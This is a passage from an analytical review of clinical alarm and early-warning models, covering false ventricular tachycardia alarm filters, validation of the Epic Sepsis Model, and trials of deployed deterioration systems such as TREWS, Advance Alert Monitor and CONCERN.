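Syed and Yasaei show this in their 15 runs on the whole dataset, using the 885 policies. Each alarm counts three times, once for each random starting point, so there are 4,323 true alarms. With a 5% budget, the system silenced 105 of them, or 2.4%. With a 10% budget, it silenced 690, or 16%. It still met the 10% budget because the budget limits the share of silenced alarms that are true, and 690 was only 6.8% of the 10,138 alarms it silenced.

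Doubling the budget from 5% to 10% silenced more than six times as many true alarms. It also raised the share of false alarms suppressed from 38% to 88%, partly because every run now had a policy that passed, whereas four runs had suppressed nothing under the 5% budget. The larger budget silenced one more true alarm for about every nine more false ones, which does more harm than good if silencing a true alarm is 30 times as harmful as letting a false one through.

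The possible harm also grows with the number of false alarms. If the system suppressed every false alarm and used its whole budget *b*, the share of true alarms silenced would be

(false alarms / true alarms) × *b* / (1 − *b*)

VTaC has about 2.5 false alarms for each true one, so a budget that lets up to 5% of silenced alarms be true could allow the system to silence up to 13% of all true alarms. In the month that Drew and colleagues studied, there were about 6.7 false ventricular tachycardia alarms for each true one, and the same budget could allow up to 35%. The actual share on VTaC was much lower. But a hospital with many false alarms should set a separate limit on the share of true alarms silenced, because a 5% budget doesn't guarantee that it will keep 95% of them.

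### How far the guarantee reaches

The binomial calculation treats every alarm as an independent draw from the same population. VTaC averages more than two alarms per recording, and alarms from one patient tend to resemble each other, so its alarms contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Syed and Yasaei repeated the analysis by resampling whole recordings, and the same policies passed. They call this only an approximate check. VTaC also has no patient identifiers, so they could not tell whether two recordings came from the same person.

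The guarantee applies to alarms on average, and the system does worse in some groups. About 6% of the alarms had no usable pulse or pressure signal. Under the 5% budget, 16 of the 213 alarms that the system suppressed in this group were true (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 when all the signals were available (2.9%). This fits the reasoning behind filters, since these patients have no second signal to check the ECG against. Syed and Yasaei point out that a hospital could refuse to suppress any alarm in this group with little drawback.

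A hospital would probably also need its own expert-judged alarms, because its patients and monitors may differ from those in VTaC. Syed and Yasaei estimate that for every one of their 15 runs to have a policy that passed, a 5% budget would require about 2,000 judged alarms with 59 policies and about 4,000 with 885. A 2% budget would require more than 8,000. Judging that many would be a lot of work for one hospital, since the experts behind VTaC made about 12,300 judgements to produce 5,037 usable alarms.

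Syed and Yasaei also did not measure the work of reviewing deferred alarms. Reviewing one immediately would interrupt a nurse much as the original alarm would have, but leaving it until later could delay treatment of a dangerous rhythm.

The preprint is also very new, and it lists mistakes that an audit found in an earlier draft, including figures whose values did not come from any stored result. Syed and Yasaei say they have corrected the mistakes, but they have not yet released their code, so other researchers can't rerun the analysis exactly.

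### Comparing recent filters

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, report a score of 85.08 on VTaC, calculated with the 2015 challenge's formula. During training, their network also reconstructs the patient's arterial pressure using a simple model of blood flowing into elastic arteries. An electrical disturbance on the ECG has no matching pressure wave, so this added task should make the network less likely to mistake the disturbance for a heartbeat.

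The paper attributes most of the improvement to the blood-flow model, but its own comparisons make this uncertain. The network scored 81.71 without any reconstruction and 84.16 with reconstruction but no blood-flow model. Adding the model raised the score by less than one further point, and scores varied by more than one point between training runs. Learning to reconstruct the second signal may matter more than the blood-flow model.

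In *SL-S4Wave*, Wu, Deep and colleagues (2026) trained a network first on unlabelled recordings and then on alarms judged true or false. It scored 83.25 on VTaC but 69.57 on an older set from the intensive care database MIMIC II, even though they also trained it on judged alarms from that set. It kept about 94% of true alarms in both sets, but silenced 87% of false alarms in VTaC and 60% in the older set. A good result on one collection of alarms may therefore be of little use in predicting performance at another hospital.

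The table compares filters on the official VTaC test alarms. It includes the 2015 rule-based winner and the best neural network from the original VTaC paper. The last column, calculated here from the published error rates, gives each filter's weighted error total, counting each silenced true alarm as 30 false alarms let through.

| Filter | True alarms kept | False alarms silenced | Score | Cost at 30 to 1 |
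|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm sounds) | 100% | 0% | 28 | 345 |
| Silence everything | 0% | 100% | 33 | 4,110 |
| 2015 winner | 94.2% | 62.9% | 67 | 366 |
| Best original VTaC network | 92.0% | 85.5% | 80 | 379 |
| Wu and colleagues | 94.0% | 87.0% | 83 | 292 |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | 95.8% | about 87% | 85 | 218 |
| Syed and Yasaei, threshold chosen for the score | 97.1% | 81.7% | 83 | 182 |
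| Syed and Yasaei, 5% budget | 98.5% | 74.8% | 80 | 147 |

Silencing every alarm scores higher than using no filter, which is absurd for a safety device. If missing a real alarm is counted as 30 times as harmful as a false alarm, the 2015 winner and the best original network would both do more harm than good, assuming staff answered every alarm. The certified policy scores lower than the three newest alternatives in the table, but its errors do the least total harm.

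Much of this difference comes from where each team set its threshold. Most chose the threshold that gave the best score, which suits a hospital where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. They could choose a more cautious one without retraining the network. The 30-to-1 ratio is only a rough guide, because it comes from estimates for missed deteriorations in general. The harm from a silenced alarm may range from none, for a three-second run of beats, to death, for a cardiac arrest.

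The differences in score are also small for a test with only 137 true alarms. Syed and Yasaei calculate a 95% interval of 78.5 to 86.8 around their score of 83.33, and the scores of the other two 2026 filters in the table and of the best original network all fall within it.

*Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) also used VTaC. Its filter kept 94% of true alarms, and 95% of the alarms it let through were true. These results are harder to compare because, as Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues note, the filter used data from after the alarm. Its six-minute window includes the minute after the alarm began, so a nurse who waited for the result could reach a patient in cardiac arrest a minute late.

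In *SigmaMedStat*, Ramachandran (2026) used only the last minute before each alarm in 498 recordings from the 2015 challenge. The filter wrongly classed 65 of 158 true alarms as false, and Ramachandran considers it unfit for use on its own. In 85 of its 117 errors, the network assigned the wrong answer a confidence above 80%, so sending only uncertain alarms to a person would have missed most of the errors.

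### From stored recordings to the bedside

These papers report tests on stored recordings, not at the bedside, and the unreadable recordings had usually been removed. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues also damaged the signals in some of their recordings. Removing the arterial pressure signal lowered the score by 1.3 points, while replacing it with random noise lowered it by 5.0. The same changes to the finger-clip signal lowered the score by 4.9 and 6.4 points. A clip that produces a bad signal may therefore harm a filter's performance more than one that has come off completely.

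*Ventricular tachycardia and in hospital mortality* comes somewhat closer to clinical practice by comparing the death rates associated with alerts from bedside monitors and from a new algorithm. But it is also retrospective, so it can't show how nurses respond when an algorithm removes some of their alarms.

Nurses may respond better to filtered alarms, since students in the chemical plant experiment answered more alarms when the PPV was higher, and the certified filter would raise the PPV on VTaC to about 61%. But that figure is only the share of alarms for which the monitor named the rhythm correctly. In the study by Drew and colleagues, about 7% of true alarms called for treatment, excluding those from the patient with the implanted device. If the same is true in VTaC, only about 4% of the alarms left after filtering would call for treatment, and a nurse might still learn to ignore them.

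## Validation studies of sepsis and deterioration models

An expert can judge a heart-rhythm alarm from a few seconds of recording. An early-warning model is harder to judge because the event it predicts may be hours away. In a validation study, researchers run the model on data from patients who were not included in building it, then compare its scores with what later happened to those patients.

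Researchers validating a sepsis model have to choose a time horizon, which is how far ahead the model is meant to predict sepsis. If the model raises an alert at noon and the patient develops sepsis at nine in the evening, the alert is false under a four-hour horizon but true under a twelve-hour one. The researchers also need an outcome definition that determines whether and when the patient had sepsis. If the score updates every 15 minutes and stays above the threshold until nine, they have to decide whether to count one correctly flagged patient or 36 separate predictions.

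### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records software used in many US hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

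Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model in a fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold Wong and colleagues used, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap between the AUROCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which one of the researchers calls imprecise in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate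 than claimed*.

Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this mattered. The evaluation covered 77,000 adults, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers used only predictions made before treatment began. Version 1 therefore did no better than chance before treatment, when a warning would have been most useful.

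### Defining sepsis

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so researchers use definitions that a computer can apply to the medical record. They usually use Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function at around the same time. In practice, an infection counts as suspected if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats may be the one who most needs an alert, but researchers count that patient as not having sepsis and any alert as false.

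Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the Epic model on 198,494 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They scored it against Sepsis-3, SEP-1 (which Medicare, the public insurer, uses to assess the quality of hospital care) and the Adult Sepsis Event (which public health agencies use to track how common sepsis is). The PPVs and lead times in the table are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity. Lead time is the time from when the score crossed the threshold to the defined onset of sepsis.

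| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model had its best AUROC under SEP-1, but its PPV was lower than under Sepsis-3, largely because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition.

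Doctors may also want to act before the formal onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert four hours before onset would have come three hours after that point. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a prepared case than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

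### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each site had tuned the model and just begun using it for alerts. The model scored every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the researchers discarded scores produced after a patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 encounters (3.3%).

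For each site, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of encounters with sepsis, then applied it to every individual score. The number needed to evaluate (NNE) is how many scores above the threshold staff would have to check to find one followed by sepsis within the time horizon.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
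| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity per encounter | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sensitivity per prediction, 4 hours | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| PPV per prediction, 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| NNE, 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| NNE, 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| NNE, rest of stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

These figures imply that the model flagged about 6,100 of 32,642 encounters at Michigan in four months, or about 51 patients a day. About 7 of those 51 later developed sepsis.

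In calculating the 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis definition in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Many of them were probably visibly ill on arrival, in which case a missing alert may have mattered little.

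Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. At the same 60% sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of 7% to 14%, about half that of version 2. The comparison may slightly favour version 2, because clinicians saw its alerts while version 1 ran in the background. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, which made the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the sites switched models.

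### How one model produces both sets of figures

A hypothetical patient develops sepsis after five days in hospital, and his score, updated every 15 minutes, stays above the threshold for the last 24 hours before onset. Counting by encounter gives one true positive and no false alerts. If each prediction is counted separately, he has 96 scores above the threshold, but only the last 16 fall within four hours of onset. The other 80 count as false positives, so his PPV is 17% even though the model flagged him correctly.

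Patients who never develop sepsis lower the prediction-level PPV further. If such a patient stays above the threshold for two days, the model has one false positive when counting by encounter but 192 when counting by prediction.

Sensitivity also falls when it is measured per prediction rather than per encounter, because an encounter counts as a hit if any score crosses the threshold before onset. If a patient's score crosses it briefly on the second day and sepsis begins on the fifth, the encounter is a hit, but all 16 predictions in the four hours before onset are misses.

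The base rate also depends on whether it is calculated per stay or per prediction. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) reports that 48% of intensive care stays included a death, new breathing support or new drugs to raise blood pressure, but only 2.8% of hourly predictions came within 24 hours before such an event. These figures are only a rough guide, because the preprint reports more hourly predictions than its sampling rule would allow.

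NNE falls down the table because more alerts count as true over a longer horizon. This can change whether an alert is worth checking. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth checking when NNE is below 31. Only Emory's alerts meet that threshold over four hours, but all except Michigan's do over twelve.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the untuned version of the model by patient and by prediction, using 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston and a threshold of 25. The AUROC was 0.86 when counted by patient, with 6 false alerts for every true one, but 0.62 when counted by prediction over eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

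Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which discards any earlier false alerts. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. At least half of those stays were shorter than eight hours, which gave the score less time to cross the threshold. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis, compared with 6.8 days for those with it.

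The AUROC of 0.62 is also much lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found when they counted by prediction. Local tuning may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival, so separating early hours from late ones raises a pooled AUROC but doesn't help a nurse choose which of several patients to see first.

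Which count to use depends on how the hospital uses the score. If the score puts patients on a watch list, the hospital needs the figures per encounter, because each patient joins the list once. If every alert sends a nurse to the bedside, the figures per prediction are closer to the nurse's experience, but they overstate the workload unless the system pages the nurse every 15 minutes.

### Why the threshold differs between hospitals

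According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. At Michigan, 60% sensitivity required a threshold of 14, so a threshold of 25 would miss more than 40% of sepsis cases. At Emory, a threshold of 37 was low enough for 60% sensitivity, so a threshold of 25 would catch more than 60% of cases but raise more false alerts than a threshold of 37.

One reason is that the score is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Each site had also tuned the model on its own patients, so the same score could indicate different risks at different hospitals.

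The patients differ as well. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, where fewer than half of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict, because the patient is often already ill for another reason. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one hospital group, where the AUROC over eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They suggest that patients in intensive care all have fairly high risk, which makes them harder to tell apart.

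Wong and colleagues did not test how much each of these causes contributed. Whatever the causes, a hospital can't safely use another hospital's threshold until it has measured sensitivity and PPV on its own patients.

### Silencing repeat alerts

Hospitals can block further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour block and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but positive predictive value (PPV) remained low, so clinicians would still have to evaluate many patients to find one true case. They note that blocking alerts cannot make them more accurate.

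With an eight-hour block, for example, the invented patient's 96 scores above the threshold produce only three alerts, at 24, 16 and 8 hours before onset, so staff have far less to check. But over a four-hour horizon, all three alerts count as false and the patient counts as missed. Over a twelve-hour horizon, only the last alert counts as true.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour block, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

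The harm this does depends on what happens after the first alert. If a nurse examines the patient and finds nothing, she will get no further alert for eight hours, even if he becomes much worse. If she arranges to check him every two hours, the block does little harm. The AUROC doesn't distinguish these cases. If the calculation counted every blocked hour as having no alert, it also penalised the model for not repeating a correct alert. A safer rule might let a sharp rise in the score trigger a new alert during the block, but neither study tested one.

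### How much warning the alerts give

For the sepsis cases that version 2 flagged, Wong and colleagues report median lead times of 1.9 hours at Emory, 4.2 at MetroHealth, 7.3 at Michigan and 10.3 at Oregon. One passage in their discussion gives the range as 1.5 to 9.1 hours instead.

A long lead time does not always mean that the model detected the infection early. The researchers measured lead time from the first score above the threshold, and at Oregon a quarter of the flagged patients crossed the threshold more than 81 hours before onset. Some of those early scores may have reflected general frailty or a recent arrival, when the patient had no sign of the infection that came days later. A nurse who responded to such an alert might have found nothing to treat.

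A better test is whether the alert comes before clinicians suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues took the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show if tissues are getting enough oxygen) as the sign of suspicion. The median alert lead before that order was 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan, with the other two sites in between. At Oregon, the median was 3.4 hours, but for at least a quarter of the flagged patients the lead was practically zero. The AUROC fell only slightly on this test, to between 0.80 and 0.90, whereas version 1 had done no better than chance in the similar test by Kamran and colleagues.

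Dutta and colleagues also found no loss of AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they used only predictions from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only those from before the first lactate test. If the lactate test is often the first sign that a doctor is worried, version 2 may still depend partly on the doctor's suspicion.

These studies can't show whether the warning helped anyone. Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. ran the model silently, so no clinician could act on its scores. Wong et al. studied four sites where clinicians did receive alerts, but did not measure how often clinicians acted on them or whether acting helped the patient. The 60% sensitivity is therefore an upper limit on effective sensitivity at that threshold. Finding out whether alerts prevent deaths requires a study that compares patients treated with and without them.

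### Alarms for patients treated at home

Some hospitals now treat acutely ill patients at home, with wearable sensors that send readings to the clinical team. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compares three kinds of alarm on the recorded data of 526 such patients. The first used fixed limits that the clinical teams had set for heart rate and breathing rate, along with a fall alarm. The second used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). The third was an anomaly detector, a machine-learning model trained without labelled examples to detect unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing rate and activity.

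An alarm counted as true if the record showed a change in the patient's care. The last two columns are calculated here from the published rates and PPVs, with each alarm treated separately.

| | Alarms per patient-hour | PPV | True alarms per 100 patient-days | False alarms per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 0.132 | 7.3% | 23 | 294 |
| NEWS | 0.005 | 24.7% | 3 | 9 |
| Anomaly detector | 0.032 | 18.1% | 14 | 63 |

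NEWS had the best PPV and by far the fewest alarms, but it raised only about one eighth as many true alarms as the fixed limits. It may have missed most of the events that changed a patient's care, or the fixed limits may have sounded many times for each event. The figures don't show which, or how many events each kind of alarm missed.

None of the three methods was good at identifying patients with serious safety problems. The AUROC for a combined measure of such problems was 0.557 for fixed limits, 0.578 for NEWS and 0.656 for the anomaly detector. Biofourmis, a company that sells remote monitoring technology, funded the study.

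True alarms are especially hard to identify at home, where no nurse is present to record what was happening. *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms* uses a set of NEWS2 rules as a proxy for ground truth. The rules flagged 21% of the time windows, but without feedback on individual alarms, the researchers could not confirm that those patients had needed attention.

Detectors are easier to compare when they are set to the same sensitivity. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* compares a new model with NEWS2 this way in intensive care patients. At its emergency threshold, NEWS2 had a sensitivity of 40% per prediction and raised 0.76 alarms per bed-day. The new model reached 42% with 0.05 alarms per bed-day, about one seventeenth as many. The researchers counted at most one alarm in each eight-hour block, so both alarm rates assume some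 silencing. The model's threshold was at the very top of its scale. Both detectors missed more than half of the predictions they should have flagged.

### BEACON in intensive care

BEACON is an early-warning model at the University Hospital of Bern, Switzerland. Every five minutes, it uses bedside readings and laboratory results to estimate an intensive care patient's risk of circulatory or respiratory failure. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot in which the hospital stored the inputs and result of every prediction for 212 admissions.

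The team had set the threshold to catch 80% of events in a test on records of patients admitted in 2018 and 2019. After each alarm, the system blocked further alarms for a period that grew longer if the patient remained at high risk.

Staff soon complained that BEACON sounded too often just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all logged alarms did come in the first hour after admission. The alarm rate in that hour was almost the same for patients who later had circulatory or respiratory failure (16.4% per patient-hour) as for patients who stayed stable (17.4%), so an alarm in the first hour was practically no help in predicting who would deteriorate.

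The hospital stopped sending doctors BEACON alarms from that hour. This seems sensible, because doctors are usually at the bedside then and the alarms did not separate the two groups. It also avoids the usual trade-off, since raising the threshold for the whole stay would have removed useful alarms later on.

The log also showed a problem that staff could not have noticed from the alarms. Among patients who would have circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if their last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so the model had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign of safety. A low score could then reassure a nurse about a patient whom nobody had examined closely.

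The developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it small, but they had excluded periods with missing blood pressure or lactate measurements, when the effect is strongest. A validation study that excludes incomplete records can therefore miss a serious weakness. Similarly, filters for rhythm alarms look better when researchers remove unreadable recordings.

In the pilot, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen moments without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that the alarm may not have prompted the test, because the doctor could have noticed the same decline that the model detected. The extra tests also complicate the scoring. BEACON's definition of circulatory failure requires a high lactate result, so an alarm can count as correct because it led to a test that recorded a failure that would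 otherwise have gone unrecorded.

The pilot was part of a randomised trial in which two units of the intensive care department alternate between periods with and without BEACON alarms. The trial will compare deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure.

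## Trials and before-and-after studies of deployed systems

To find out whether alerts help patients, researchers need a comparison group of equally ill patients whose staff get no alerts, and such a group is hard to find. Hospitals rarely introduce an early-warning model by itself. They also train staff, write new rules and sometimes hire nurses to handle the alerts. They then compare deaths with those in an earlier period or at another hospital.

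### TREWS and the quick responders

In 2022 a team at Johns Hopkins reported on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model running in five hospitals. A clinician who receives an alert has to evaluate it, and confirms it if sepsis seems likely. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts and flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

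That works out to about 28,100 evaluated alerts and 10,700 confirmed ones. Clinicians kept looking at the alerts even though they agreed with only 38% of those they evaluated, much like the students in the chemical plant who checked most alarms at a PPV of 30% when checking was quick. If clinicians evaluated alerts for real sepsis as often as other alerts, they looked at an alert for about 73% of all sepsis cases (0.82 × 0.89). The 38% is only a rough estimate of PPV, because clinicians may confirm a wrong alert or dismiss a correct one.

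The best-known result is a link between prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts and fewer deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients and that the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the alert had identified. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) reports that, after adjustment, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert came before antibiotics.

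Every patient in this comparison had an alert, but the groups differ in how the clinician responded, and clinicians don't respond at random. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis set off an alert, and a prompt response makes no difference to any of them. Half have typical signs, such as a fever and an obvious infection, and 10% of them die. The other half have a confusing mixture of illnesses, and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the alerts in the first half and 40% in the second.

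| | Typical signs | Confusing signs | All patients | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 350 (35 deaths) | 200 (40 deaths) | 550 (75 deaths) | 13.6% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 150 (15 deaths) | 300 (60 deaths) | 450 (75 deaths) | 16.7% |

In this invented case, prompt confirmation goes with 3 points fewer deaths without saving anyone.

Adjustment can remove this kind of difference if the record contains whatever made the clinician respond sooner. The record usually includes blood pressure and laboratory results, but it is less likely to include how the patient looked or how many other patients the doctor had that hour. Kshatri similarly points out that clinicians may confirm faster when a patient's course already looks more actionable. The bias could also run the other way. If doctors hurry to the patients who look worst, the promptly confirmed group is sicker, and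 the comparison understates the benefit.

Even a perfect adjustment would estimate the effect of confirming an alert quickly, not the effect of having TREWS. A doctor who confirms within minutes may already have suspected sepsis and might have given antibiotics just as soon without the alert. To estimate what TREWS adds, researchers would need, for comparison, patients whose doctors never received its alerts.

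Reviews don't always keep this distinction. In *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) write that deaths "were reduced" when clinicians acted on the alerts. They describe the evidence as coming from over 590,000 encounters, but the analysis of deaths used about 1% of that number.

### Remote nurses who screen the alerts

The study of Advance Alert Monitor, a system used by the US health care group Kaiser Permanente, had a comparison group of the kind TREWS lacks. The system calculates a risk score every hour for adults on wards outside intensive care. When the score passes the threshold, a remote nurse reviews the patient's record. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the nurse then contacts the hospital's rapid response team, critical care staff who go to deteriorating patients on ordinary wards. The team makes a structured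 assessment and decides the next step with the patient's doctor. Ward staff therefore don't have to deal with alerts the remote nurse dismisses.

Kaiser Permanente introduced the system one hospital after another in Northern California between 2016 and 2019, so Escobar and colleagues (2020) could compare patients at hospitals already using it with patients who crossed the same threshold at hospitals not yet using it. Taj and colleagues report a total of 43,949 hospital stays at 19 hospitals.

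| | System in use | Not yet in use |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Length of stay | 6.7 days | 7.5 days |

These figures come from Medical Xpress and appear to be unadjusted. The adjusted risk of death with the system in use was 0.84 times the risk without it (95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). That ratio would lower a death rate of 20.4% to 17.1%, so adjustment removes more than a quarter of the raw gap. The remaining benefit is still large, and Taj and colleagues put it at 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients.

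This design is much stronger than comparing one year with the next. If care were improving everywhere, deaths would also fall at the hospitals still waiting for the system, and the researchers could allow for that. But nobody randomised the order in which hospitals started. A hospital with keen managers and a well-staffed response team might have started early and would have done better even without the system.

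Patients with an alert were also less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, which suggests that, besides finding patients who could recover, the programme's teams spoke to patients and families about what treatment could still achieve. The lower death rate can't be explained by patients leaving hospital before they died, because it includes deaths anywhere within 30 days of the alert. Studies that count only deaths in hospital can't rule out that explanation.

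St. Luke's, a health network in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, has a similar arrangement using the Epic Deterioration Index, a general early-warning model from the company that makes the Epic Sepsis Model. When a patient's score rises above 60, an alert goes to a remote centre where a nurse monitors all the patients on three screens. If the patient is deteriorating quickly, the alert may also go straight to the ward staff or the response team. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* reports the network's own figures for 2022 to 2024, which show that cardiac arrests fell by 34% and survival after an arrest rose from 24% to 36%.

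If the number of patients stayed the same, these two changes together mean that about as many people survived an arrest as before. For every 100 arrests before the change, 24 patients survived. Afterwards there were 66 arrests, and 36% of 66 is also about 24. On that assumption, the whole drop was in arrests that ended in death. Staff may have reached the sickest patients in time to prevent their arrests. But the figures would look the same if more dying patients had agreed not to be resuscitated, since hospitals usually don't count such a death as a cardiac arrest. Without a comparison group or a count of all deaths, nobody can tell which happened.

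It is also unclear from the newspaper's account of one alert how much time the index gains. A nurse had just noticed a patient's fast heartbeat and was about to open the chart when a critical care doctor rushed in, alerted by the index to a fall in oxygen. The alert brought the doctor sooner, but the nurse was already attending to the patient.

### A display that interrupts nobody

CONCERN, another early-warning model, shows each patient's risk as a colour on a screen. It sends no alert, and staff don't have to act when the colour changes. Most models rely on vital signs and laboratory results, but CONCERN uses nurses' documentation. A worried nurse may check a patient more often and write more notes, and a model can detect this pattern before the patient's vital signs become abnormal.

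BEACON, the Swiss intensive care model, had a weakness in that it had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign of safety. CONCERN is designed to use the same kind of information, in this case how much nurses document about a patient. In effect, it alerts colleagues to a nurse's unease that they might otherwise not hear about. Like BEACON, it could wrongly rate a patient who is getting worse as safe, if nurses are too busy to document much.

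Researchers tested CONCERN in a cluster-randomised trial, assigning whole hospital units rather than individual patients to the display or to usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the display, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. Patients in units with the display also had shorter stays.

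Random assignment gives this trial the strongest design of the deterioration-system studies described here. Managers who were keen on the display could not choose it for their own units, and general improvements over time would affect both groups. The display came without a new team or a required response, so extra staff can't explain the result either.

The size of the benefit is harder to believe. Deaths were 42% lower with the display, a much larger relative reduction than Kaiser Permanente achieved with remote nurses and response teams. If the two groups were about equal in size, there were roughly 165 deaths in one and 285 in the other, or about six per unit. Deaths are likely to concentrate in a few units, such as those for cancer patients. If chance put more of these units in one group, the death rates would differ even if the display had no effect. Patients who leave earlier also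 have less time to die in hospital, so shorter stays could account for part of the gap. A smaller benefit seems more likely than none, but a second trial that counts deaths after discharge would resolve much of the uncertainty.

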